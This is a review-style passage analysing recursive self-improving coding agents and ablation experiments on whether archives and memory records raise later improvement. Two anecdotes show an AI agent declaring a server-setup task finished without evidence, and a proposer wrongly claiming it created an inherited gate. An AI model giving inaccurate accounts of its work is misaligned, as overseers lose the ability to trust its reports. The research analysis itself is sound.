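An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.1. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets 0.047, so the system picks it as a parent about half as often. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, the weaker one is slightly more likely to be picked.

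The archive leaves out most of what a record of failures would contain. The system discards any child that can no longer edit code and doesn't count it in $n$, so a parent whose children have all failed this way keeps the same weight. In the main run, 51.3% of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so the other 39 never entered the archive. The archive affects where the next attempt starts, but the model that proposes improvements doesn't get a list of the changes already tried on that parent.

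### What the system gained, and what the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 generations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, and 38.0% of 50 Polyglot tasks, up from 14.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain is probably smaller partly because the agent was selected for its top score on the 50 tasks, and a top score on so few tasks usually involves some luck.

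The winning SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, at generations 4 and 56. The keep-only-if-better rule would have rejected both. However, the scores are noisy, so these two may not have been worse agents than their parents. The run also doesn't show whether a lineage whose scores never dropped would have reached as high a score.

Zhang and colleagues then ran three reduced versions. One had no archive and always modified its latest agent that could still edit code. Another kept the archive but always modified the best agent so far. The third also kept the archive, but the original agent made all the modifications.

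| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the system gained 3 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. But this version has to build on its latest agent even if that agent is much worse than its parent, so it can't undo a harmful change. A system that keeps a new version only if it is better than the current one can undo harmful changes while storing just one program.

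The version that always modifies the best agent is close to that rule, and it recovers 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 lost on Polyglot. Most of the drop from deleting the archive therefore seems to come from losing the best version. Branching from weaker agents as well accounts for the remaining 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, which is the better estimate of what a whole archive adds to a single saved copy. The improver never reads about earlier attempts, so this gain likely comes from variety and the choice of parent.

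Keeping the improver fixed reduces the system's gain on SWE-bench about as much as always modifying the best agent does. The system gains 19 points with a fixed improver, compared with 30 when each agent modifies itself. Both versions use the same archive and the same rule for choosing parents, so the difference is evidence for recursive self-improvement.

Only the full system has data on how much its scores vary. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Variation of that size couldn't explain the gap to the version without an archive, but an 8-point gap is less certain because the variation in the reduced versions is unknown. The comparison also uses the same number of generations for each version, rather than the same budget. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or with a fixed improver cost about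 $10,000. Part of the extra cost probably comes from testing more agents, since only a third of the new agents in those two reduced versions could still edit code.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to choose what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, removes this restriction by combining the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes changes in one program, all of which the system can rewrite. The part that proposes changes can also read the results of earlier evaluations. The rule for choosing parents remains fixed in the main experiments.

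They tested the system on two tasks at once: predicting whether a machine-learning conference accepted a given paper, and writing a reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour, to train a simulated four-legged robot. The system practises on rewards for walking, and in the final test it must write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. They ran each version five times for 100 generations. The table gives the median test score of the best agents, with 95% intervals in brackets.

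| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

On both tasks, the full system did better than the versions without an archive or with a fixed improver. Zhang and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant at the 5% level in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. If the pairs are runs, five pairs can reach that level only if the test is one-sided and the full system wins every pair. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant.

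The starting agent scores zero on paper review because its answers are in the wrong format, not because the language model can't judge papers. The interval for the version without an archive reaches 0.560, so at least some runs seem to have fixed the format. This version's median of zero therefore mostly means that it often failed to find the fix or lost it again. The fix is easy to lose because each new agent replaces the last, and an agent that fails a short first test on either task is not fully evaluated on both.

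Here too, deleting the archive has several effects that the experiment can't separate. The system can't return to an agent that worked, and it has no other lines of agents to develop. The improver may also have fewer past results to read, which wasn't a factor in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Agents that built their own memory

The starting program kept no notes, but some agents added code to keep them. One agent added code that logged the score of every generation and compared the average of the last five scores with the average of the previous five. Another added feature was a persistent memory for explanations and plans, which the improver consulted before its next change.

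According to one stored note, generation 55 judged papers most accurately, at 63%, but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced at 61%, so the next step should combine them. A note written about 20 minutes later records that accuracy had fallen to 52% and that the agent was accepting 94% of papers, and gives an overcorrection in generation 65 as the cause. A third note, written three minutes after that, describes a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection.

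Zhang and colleagues tested whether such improvements carry over to a new subject by taking agents from the runs on papers and robots and using them to grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept the improver fixed and measured how much the test score rose over 50 generations. Each condition again had five runs.

| What they transferred | Median gain in 50 generations |
|---|---|
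| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Only the part that proposes changes | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. An improver that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots was much better than the original improver at producing a mathematics grader. The same transfer with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave a median gain of zero.

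Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to features such as score tracking and persistent memory, based on their reading of the agents' code and notes. But the experiment moved the improver as a whole, so it doesn't show how well the same improver would do with an empty notebook or none. Other skills could also explain much of the gain. For example, the starting grader scored zero because of its output format, and an improver that had already dealt with this problem in paper review would have a large advantage.

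The advantage was mostly speed. In a longer test, the improver could keep changing for 200 generations. Runs that began with transferred agents reached a median of 0.640 and runs that began with the original agent reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The improvements carried over to a new subject, but these runs don't establish that they compound.

The group transferred the agents whose descendants had improved most, giving less credit for gains that took more generations to appear. A separate project had already built a search method around rating agents by their descendants.

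### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first appeared October 2025) and found it weak. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

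They rate an agent $a$ by what they call clade-metaproductivity. Suppose the system modifies $a$ next and then continues to the end of its budget. Let $C(a)$ be the final clade of $a$, including $a$ itself, and let $U$ be the share of tasks an agent can solve. If the system can identify the best agent at the end, the measure is

$$\text{CMP}(a) = E\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big].$$

This value is the expected score of the best agent in the family. It also depends on the current archive and on how the system will choose parents later.

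Nobody can calculate this expectation during a run, so the system estimates it by pooling the test results of the agent and its descendants so far:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{all tests in the clade}}.$$

For example, suppose an agent passed 4 tests out of 10, and its two children passed 21 out of 30 and 5 out of 20. The clade has passed 30 out of 60, so the agent's estimate is 50%. Another agent passed 6 out of 10, but its only child passed 3 out of 20, so its estimate is 30%. The system would usually modify the first agent, although the second scored higher on its own tests. To leave room for exploration, the system draws a random number for each agent and modifies the agent with the highest number. The draws centre near the clade's pass rate and vary more when the clade has taken few tests.

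The estimate is an average, but the quantity it estimates is a maximum. The system narrows this difference by giving more tests to agents that have done well, so that they count for more in the average. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, and otherwise runs another test. After 800 tests, a run therefore has about 55 agents.

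### How well present scores predict descendants

To check the assumption behind earlier systems, Wang and colleagues took finished runs and found the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then calculated how strongly that score correlated with the rating each system had used for the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies its best agent so far, both use the agent's own score as its rating. The correlations below give more weight to ratings based on more tests.

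| Rating | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Pooled results of the clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in descendants' success that a linear prediction accounts for. An agent's own score accounted for between 8% and 20%, and the clade's results for 61% and 39%. Wang and colleagues left the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant out of the clade's rating, which would otherwise have included the result it was supposed to predict.

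Despite these figures, the clade measure is no better than an agent's own score at picking out a promising newcomer, because an agent without children has no other results to pool. The measure becomes more informative only after the agent has had generations of descendants. Each row also comes from a different run with different agents, and noisy test scores would weaken the correlations for present scores even if true ability were a good predictor.

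With a budget of 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score from 40% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1%. Each benchmark had about 60 tasks, so each lead amounts to two tasks. The difference in computing time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also runs tests and modifications in parallel and stops testing weak agents early, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rating agents by their descendants.

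A larger run gives better evidence that the method produces useful agents. After 8,000 tests on the full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agents' score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the agents had never seen, their score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the exact clade measure could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem makes these assumptions:

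- Only the final agent's score counts, and nothing earned along the way matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
- The machine knows exactly how its goal measures agents.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each modification uses one unit of a fixed, known budget.

At each step, the machine receives a parent agent, its child and the remaining budget. It keeps one of the two agents and then modifies it. When the budget runs out, the machine returns the last parent or the last child.

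The proof relies on this machine never going back to an agent it has rejected. The agent it finally returns must belong to the clade of the agent it keeps now, so that agent's clade measure equals the expected final score of keeping it. The machine therefore makes the best decision by comparing the clade measures of parent and child. For example, suppose a parent scores 50% and its child 45%. If the best final result would average 55% from the parent and 60% from the child, the machine should accept the child despite its lower current score.

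The result concerns the exact measure, so it gives no guarantee for a system that uses the pooled estimate. It also applies to a machine that follows a single line of agents, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine can branch from any agent in its archive. Several of the result's assumptions remove difficulties that the original Gödel machine was meant to handle, such as the time proofs take and the impossibility of repeating a trial.

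The clade measure resembles Wang's 2018 score in that both rate a program by what it is likely to lead to. Wang's score uses the expected wait for the best program, while the clade measure uses the quality expected within a budget. Wang's score is computed in advance, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates its measure from test results stored during the run. The first author of the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper is also called Wenyi Wang, but it isn't clear whether this is the same person. The 2018 paper lists Wang at the University of British Columbia, and the later paper, which doesn't cite it, lists Wang at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia.

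### Using the archive to decide what to change

In both the Darwin and Huxley systems, the improver bases each change on one agent's attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) keeps the Huxley system's method for choosing parents but also lets the improver compare stored attempts. The improver can compare one agent's attempts at two tasks to find a recurring weakness. It can also compare attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages, and adapt what worked for one to the other's code.

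A simple model in the paper shows why comparing two failures could help. Suppose each task requires five parts of the agent's code to be correct, and only one part of the code is faulty. If the agent fails one task, the fault could be in any of that task's five parts. If it also fails a second task that shares two of those parts, the fault must be in one of the two, so a random guess is right half the time instead of a fifth of the time. If the code has several faults, the two failures may have different causes, and looking only at the shared parts would then be a mistake.

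In the experiment, the Mendel and Huxley systems had the same starting agent and language model, with 200 tests and 24 modifications each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% with comparisons and to 73.3% without them. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, it rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with comparisons and to 77.9% without them. The agents developed on Polyglot then attempted a set of SWE-bench tasks in several programming languages. The Mendel agent scored 55.0%, the Huxley agent 43.3% and the starting agent 41.7%.

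This comparison comes closer to testing memory than deleting the archive does, because both systems store earlier versions and can go back to them. They differ mainly in how much of the stored evidence the improver reads. The other difference is that the Mendel system more often tests agents on tasks that other agents have failed, partly to get more attempts to compare.

Removing only one kind of comparison gives a less clear result. The Polyglot score was 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across lineages, both within two tasks of the 77.9% that the Huxley system reached with no comparisons at all. Either the two kinds of comparison help only in combination, or much of the difference between runs is luck. According to the paper, high costs limited the number of independent runs, and comparisons can't help much early in a run, when the archive contains few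 failures and few tasks that more than one lineage has tried.

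## Experiments that erase the record of earlier attempts

A more direct test of memory starts two runs from the same program, gives only one of them the record of how that program came about, and keeps everything else the same. Deleting an archive is a less direct test because it also removes the earlier versions a system could return to.

### The matched-start test

Let $p$ be the starting program, $m$ the record and $F$ the score at the end of a fixed budget. The effect of the record is

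$$\Delta = E[F \mid p, m] - E[F \mid p, \varnothing].$$

If the program were the whole state, $\Delta$ would be zero. The two runs start with the same program and so the same score, so a positive $\Delta$ means that the run with the record improved more afterwards. We can call this a recursive gain, because earlier work has raised the rate of later improvement as well as the present score.

The two runs should use the same model for doing tasks, the same model for proposing changes, and the same number of rounds, candidates and tests. The final test should use tasks that were not used in either run, since otherwise a record could help just by containing answers. The amount of computation is harder to match, because a run that reads a long record before each proposal processes more text, even if it makes the same number of proposals.

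A further difficulty is that a run with a record usually keeps adding to it. We can separate the inherited notes from the new ones with four versions of the run:

| | Can't add notes | Can add notes |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with no notes | no record | new record only |
| Starts with inherited notes | frozen record | inherited and growing record |

Comparing the frozen record with no record isolates the effect of inheritance, while using the growing record instead measures the combined effect of inheritance and new note-taking.

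### A record that passes from one run to the next

A group mostly at Google came close to this test in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*. A first run improves a harness on one set of tasks. A second run continues from the improved harness, either on different tasks or with a different model. Each run has ten rounds. In each round, a language model proposes five changes and a selector accepts at most one.

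The record groups accepted changes by the problem they were meant to solve. Each entry names a suspected cause and lists the attempts to fix it. For each attempt, the entry stores the change and the reason for it, the tasks the proposer expected the change to fix, the tasks it fixed, and the benchmark, model and round. The proposer has to write down its predictions before the test.

One entry began with a task that required the agent to set up a server that publishes files. The agent never created the required user account, tested its work through another account, and declared the task finished. The diagnosis was that the agent could end a task without evidence that anything worked, so the proposer added a gate that blocks completion if the latest commands failed or never ran. The proposer predicted that the gate would fix two tasks, and both went from one success in five attempts to five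 out of five. After two more changes to the gate, the entry recorded four correct predictions out of six.

The record keeps accepted changes, even those that fixed nothing, but leaves out rejected proposals. A run makes up to 50 proposals and records at most ten. Any benefit from the record therefore comes mainly from explaining the changes already in the program. In the four-program example, by contrast, the record helped by ruling out programs the system had already seen.

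### Ten pairs of coding runs

For the main experiment, the group improved a harness ten separate times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. From each result, they then continued twice on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, once with the record and once without it. They tested each harness with five attempts at each of 33 tasks held back from both runs. The table shows how many of these 165 attempts succeeded.

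| Pair | Start | End, without the record | End, with the record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34 | 37 | +3 |
| 2 | 28 | 29 | 32 | +3 |
| 3 | 29 | 33 | 34 | +1 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 39 | +9 |
| 5 | 29 | 31 | 34 | +3 |
| 6 | 32 | 33 | 39 | +6 |
| 7 | 31 | 33 | 36 | +3 |
| 8 | 30 | 33 | 32 | −1 |
| 9 | 32 | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| 10 | 32 | 33 | 37 | +4 |
| Mean | 30.3 | 31.9 | 35.8 | +3.9 |

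The run with the record won nine of the ten pairs. Its average lead was 2.36 percentage points (95% interval 1.05 to 3.68). If the record made no difference, one side or the other would win at least nine of the ten pairs only about 2% of the time. From the same average starting point, the runs gained 3.3 points with the record and 1.0 without it.

The effect is small in absolute terms, at about four extra successes per harness. All the pairs used the same original harness, benchmark and model. The interval accounts for random variation between runs, but not for how the result would change with other tasks.

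Both versions kept a history of the current run, including earlier test results and code changes, so the experiment tests memory inherited from a previous run. A system that also forgot its latest attempts might do much worse. The version with the record kept adding to it, so the 2.36 points reflect both the inherited notes and new notes in the same format. Freezing the record would have separated their effects. The proposer and selector also read the whole record every round, and the group matched the two versions on rounds and candidates but not on the amount of text processed.

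### Diagnoses without results

The group also made single runs in four kinds of work and added two more versions to the comparison. One started afresh from the original harness. The other inherited the improved harness and the list of suspected causes, but not the record of changes and their outcomes. The table gives the final scores on held-out tasks. Where two rows cover the same kind of work, their runs started from different original harnesses.

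| Setting | Fresh start | Improved harness only | With diagnoses | With the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks: coding | 19.39 | 20.61 | 18.79 | 24.85 |
| New tasks: coding, second harness | 19.39 | 19.39 | 20.61 | 21.82 |
| New tasks: text classification | 72.00 | 71.00 | 73.40 | 73.60 |
| New tasks: text classification, second harness | 75.92 | 74.12 | 75.52 | 77.92 |
| New tasks: office work | 82.98 | 85.07 | 85.54 | 87.89 |
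| New tasks: engineering design | 40.87 | 42.61 | 42.61 | 46.96 |
| New model: coding | 19.39 | 18.18 | 20.61 | 21.82 |
| New model: text classification | 82.72 | 80.20 | 81.32 | 83.80 |
| New model: office work | 82.98 | 73.42 | 79.22 | 84.75 |
| New model: engineering design | 40.87 | 42.61 | 46.96 | 50.43 |

Compared with inheriting only the harness, adding just the diagnoses raised the final score in eight settings, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by 1.82 points in another. On average, the diagnoses added about 1.7 points, while the full record added 4.7. The full record outperformed the diagnoses by 0.20 to 6.06 points, so knowing what someone tried and how it turned out usually helped more than knowing the suspected cause.

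Without the record, an improved harness was not reliably better than a fresh start. It finished lower in five of the ten settings and level in one. The largest loss came on office tasks, when a harness developed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was used with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That harness started about five points below the original harness and finished almost ten points below the fresh start. The run that had the full record as well as this harness finished slightly ahead of the fresh start.

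These are single runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Across the ten coding pairs, the lead had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The engineering test has only 23 held-out tasks, so the 4.35-point lead on them is equivalent to a perfect result on one more task. The full record finished first in all ten settings, which is more informative, although the settings share models and tasks and so are not independent tests.

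### How the inherited record was used

Two runs can treat the same code differently, as they did with the completion gate. When the tasks changed, the run with the record kept the gate and added checks for the new tasks. On some of these tasks, a solution can meet every requirement and still score badly because a better one exists, so the proposer added an instruction for the agent to compare its result with the best achievable value.

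The run without the record made the gate stricter and then had to repair it twice because it prevented the agent from finishing at all. The proposer also wrote that its own first round had created the gate. The run had actually inherited it, but the code didn't show where it had come from.

Better explanations don't guarantee better fixes. The proposer predicted that the new checks would fix two tasks, one of them routing light channels on a circuit board. It tried twice and fixed neither, but the selector accepted both changes anyway. A later change removed part of the second one from the program, but the record still lists that attempt as a failure. These cases illustrate how the record affected particular edits, but they don't measure how much each edit contributed to the score.

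### Inheritance across four models

In another experiment, the group passed a harness and its record through four generations of Gemini. They compared this chain with runs in which each new model started from the original harness.

| Model | Original harness | Fresh start | Inherited harness and record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 21.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
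| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2 | 88.9 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7 | 95.6 | 94.8 |

In the first row, both runs started from the original harness, so there was nothing to inherit. One of them could keep the structured record, which corresponds to the "new record only" version above. That run led by one point, and this single comparison is the only direct indication of what the record adds within a run.

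In the later rows, the chain inherited both the harness and the record, so its lead could come from either. With Gemini 4 Argon, the fresh start finished 0.8 points ahead. A difference this small between single runs could be luck. But workarounds for an older model's weaknesses may also have hindered a better one, and the earlier runs may have committed the chain to a design that a fresh start could avoid.

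### Records of an agent editing itself

In the Google experiments, one system uses the record to improve another program. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) instead studies an agent that edits its own code and then uses the edited version to make the next change. The agent looks for weaknesses in how it worked by reading records of earlier editing sessions, which contain the reasoning, commands, results and code changes. It takes no benchmark tests during this search.

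The search follows two lineages for ten generations. In one, agents look for missing abilities, and in the other, they look for better ways to change approach when something fails. At each generation, both agents receive the two records from the previous generation. The stored record therefore has a fixed length, although the program can accumulate changes for much longer.

To test the effect of the records, Yang and colleagues repeated the search without giving the agents access to them. In another version, the agents had the records, but the original agent made every change. The two final agents each attempted the same 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the table shows how many of these 240 attempts succeeded.

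| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, counted twice | 180 | 196 |
| No records | 178 | 201 |
| Fixed improver | 179 | 201 |
| Full system | 183 | 208 |

Removing the records lowered the share of tasks solved by 2.1 percentage points with GPT (five tasks) and 2.9 with DeepSeek (seven tasks). If the attempts were independent, chance would typically change such a difference by about nine tasks with GPT and eight with DeepSeek. Using the same tasks for every version reduces this noise, but each version had only one search per family of models, and another search might have found different changes. Both results are therefore only weak evidence that the records help. Yang and colleagues call for more work on how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

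Removing the records takes away two things, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The records let an agent study its past work, which is its main evidence about how it behaves because the search uses no benchmark tests. They also let each lineage copy from the other. In the sixth generation of the GPT search, for example, one lineage added a text-search tool and the other added a tool for reading long records. Each found the other's tool in the records and adopted it in the next generation.

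The tool for reading records shows how memory can make agents better at improving themselves. One generation found that several short excerpts could together make a response too large, so it limited their total size. Later generations added filters and linked each result to the command that produced it. The final agents never used this tool on the 269 benchmark tasks in the full evaluation, so if it helped, it did so by helping earlier agents make other changes. The text-search tool was more widely useful, and the GPT agents used theirs on about 9% of the tasks.

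### Notes and a complete log

The experiments so far erase memory between runs or between generations. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines memory within a single run. Its agent writes programs for problems such as placing points in a shape or planning delivery routes, and each program gets a score. The agent does not modify itself, so the experiment tests memory in search, not recursive self-improvement.

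The system stores every program and test result in a log. The agent also keeps short notes on what it has tried, what it learned and what looks promising, and rewrites them after each attempt. Before writing the next program, it reads the notes and its latest attempt. It can then retrieve up to five items from the log, such as the code from attempt 12.

Yuan and colleagues removed the two kinds of memory separately on nine problems, with 30 attempts on each. They divided each version's score by the best score any version reached on the same problem, then averaged the results.

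| Version | Average relative score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and log | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Log, but notes erased after each attempt | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Notes, but no access to the log | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| Notes, with the best program shown automatically | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Everything in the log shown every time | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Independent attempts | 0.873 | $0.118 |

Independent attempts did worst, but they remove both the record of failures and the ability to build on earlier programs. Without that ability, the agent resembles Muth's manufacturer drawing techniques at random. The version that automatically shows the agent the best program lets it build on earlier work, but still finished well below the full system.

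Access to the log mattered more than the notes, but two problems account for about four fifths of the gap in average score between the full system and the version without the log. One is to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, and the other is to plan deliveries with time limits. On each, the version without the log reached about two thirds of the full system's score. The log may therefore be of little use on many other problems.

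Showing the agent the whole log cost more than twice as much as letting it choose what to see, and gave a lower average score. This fits Hutter's point that a complete history is sufficient but hard to learn from. On a larger set of 49 programming problems, the log averaged 543 kilobytes after 50 attempts, while the notes averaged 4.9 kilobytes.

In a longer run on the triangle problem, an early program with a symmetrical arrangement crashed because it set limits for nine numbers when the design had ten. The agent's notes listed the crash as a programming error, not as evidence against the arrangement. The agent corrected the limits, and its next program raised the best score from 0.883 to 0.894. If the notes had recorded only that the program failed, the agent might have abandoned a good idea.

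Later, attempt 33 reached 0.9452, and the next 43 attempts failed to beat it. At attempt 77, the agent retrieved the code from attempt 33, combined it with two new methods and reached 0.9473. Yuan and colleagues present this as an example of long-term recovery. But attempt 33 was still the best so far, so a system that saved only its best code could have returned to it too. Any advantage from the log would have to come from what the agent learned from the 43 failures, and this one case can't show how much it learned.

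### A window of five attempts

A system can also limit its memory by keeping only the most recent attempts. *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) describes a system that uses small language models to design neural networks that classify images. The system trains each design briefly and measures its accuracy. It always keeps the best design so far, and stores the problem, the suggested change and the result for each of the last five attempts. If a design crashes, the stored result is the error message.

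Gu and colleagues describe this as a Markov property of order five. Write $A^*$ for the best design, $H_t$ for the whole history, $H_t^{(5)}$ for its last five entries and $s_t$ for the next suggestion. Then

$$P(s_t \mid A^*, H_t) = P(s_t \mid A^*, H_t^{(5)}).$$

The model that writes the suggestion also receives the latest design, so the augmented state consists of the best design, the latest design and the window. The equation holds because the system discards everything else, so it doesn't show that the discarded attempts were useless.

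The fixed window keeps the prompt short over a long search, so a run of 2,000 attempts took about 18 hours on one consumer graphics card. One of the models, DeepSeek-Coder, raised accuracy on a standard set of small images from 28.2% to 69.2%. When Gu and colleagues removed the history or the reference design, the search stagnated or got worse.

The comparison is less clear than this suggests, because on the same images the version without history once produced a design with about 66% accuracy, within about three points of the full system's best. Part of its later decline came from losing that design, which a saved copy would have prevented. Gu and colleagues also report no other window length, so we can't tell whether a history of one attempt or 50 would have worked better than five.

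A five-attempt window can't record more than five failures in a row. On a set of larger images, only 13 of DeepSeek-Coder's 2,000 attempts worked, and none did after the 30th. Gu and colleagues link the failures to the larger images. Once all five entries are errors, the window looks much the same after five failures as after 500, so the system can't follow a rule such as "start again after 20 failures". In the earlier calculation where setting up a new approach took five steps, the best policy was to give up after seven failures, and a five-attempt window can't count that far either. Adding a failure counter to the state would solve this without storing any more attempts.

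### Replaying the past

A system can also use its record of earlier attempts to test changes to the improver. In *Dream-RSI*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system whose search forms a tree, with each attempt continuing from an earlier one. A separate program, the exploration policy, decides which branches to continue and when to stop. After each round, the system tests revised policies on the stored trees and uses the best one in the next round.

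Suppose a finished search made 20 unsuccessful attempts along one branch and then 10 along another, the last of which gave the best result. A policy that alternated between the branches would have reached that result after 20 attempts instead of 30. The system can work this out from the stored scores without rerunning any attempts. The current policy is always one of the candidates, so the chosen policy can't do worse than the current one on the stored trees. It may still do worse in a new search, because replay covers only branches that have already been tried.

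In the main comparison, Zheng and colleagues also ran the system with a fixed exploration policy. The two versions behaved identically in the first round, and after that only one revised its policy. Four of the tasks were to write code for graphics chips. On two of these, the version that revised its policy produced code about as fast as the fixed version's with roughly half as many attempts. On the other two, its code was 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast after a similar number of attempts.

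The results were less consistent elsewhere. The version with revised policies did better on one of three mathematical problems, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third. On a statistical computing task with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it used 317 attempts instead of 550 and found a program that was faster on average over six new datasets. But that program was faster on only one of the six and slower on the other five.

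Zheng and colleagues also shortened the memory on one of the graphics tasks, testing new policies only on the latest round's tree. Performance, measured as the inverse of running time, was 1.59 with this restriction and 1.90 with all the stored trees. However, the version with all the trees made 786 attempts, while the restricted version made only 430. The fuller history may have produced a policy that searched more when it was worthwhile, or the extra attempts alone may have raised the score. Stopping both versions at 430 attempts would give a fairer comparison.

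On the same task, Zheng and colleagues tried turning the history into written advice about promising directions and adding it to the prompt. Final performance was lower with the advice, whether or not the system also revised its exploration policy. They suggest that the advice narrowed the search.

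## Experiments in which memory fails to help or does harm

Several other experiments have found that written notes can worsen a system's results. In most of them, agents work through a series of tasks and write notes for later ones. These agents don't edit their own programs, so only the notes change, which makes the effect of the notes easier to see. But a note that doesn't help with the next task might still help with the next change to a program.

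### Task order and chance

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two established kinds of written memory on benchmarks where an agent carries out tasks on websites. In Agent Workflow Memory, a language model writes a short procedure after each success, and the agent reads all the procedures before every later task. In ReasoningBank, the model draws lessons from failures as well as successes, and the agent reads only the notes that look most relevant.

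They ran each method three times with the tasks in their usual order and three times in each of two random orders. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the agent completed with GPT-5-mini. An agent without memory treats every task separately, so its score doesn't depend on the order.

| Benchmark and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, usual order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
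| WebArena, first random order | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second random order | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, usual order | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first random order | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second random order | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points with the tasks in their usual order and lost about 4.5 points when the order was random. Even the gain could be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear in 23% of such comparisons if memory made no difference. After three more runs each with and without memory, the gain was 1.4 points and that probability fell to 7%, still above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

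Ye and colleagues reproduced little of the gain that ReasoningBank's developers had reported. The developers found a rise of 7.2 points on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the same model, Ye and colleagues found a rise of 2.0 points with the tasks in their usual order and a fall of 1.0 with the tasks in a random order. The comparison is inexact because they used all 812 tasks and a different basic agent. They also gave the memory the true outcome of each task, while the earlier work relied on a language model's judgment of success.

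The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard. Without memory, the agent completes about 75% of the first tasks and under 40% of those after the first 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks fills its memory with notes from successes before it reaches the hard ones. Shuffling also separates any similar tasks that were adjacent, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Shuffling does not always hurt, since ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled.

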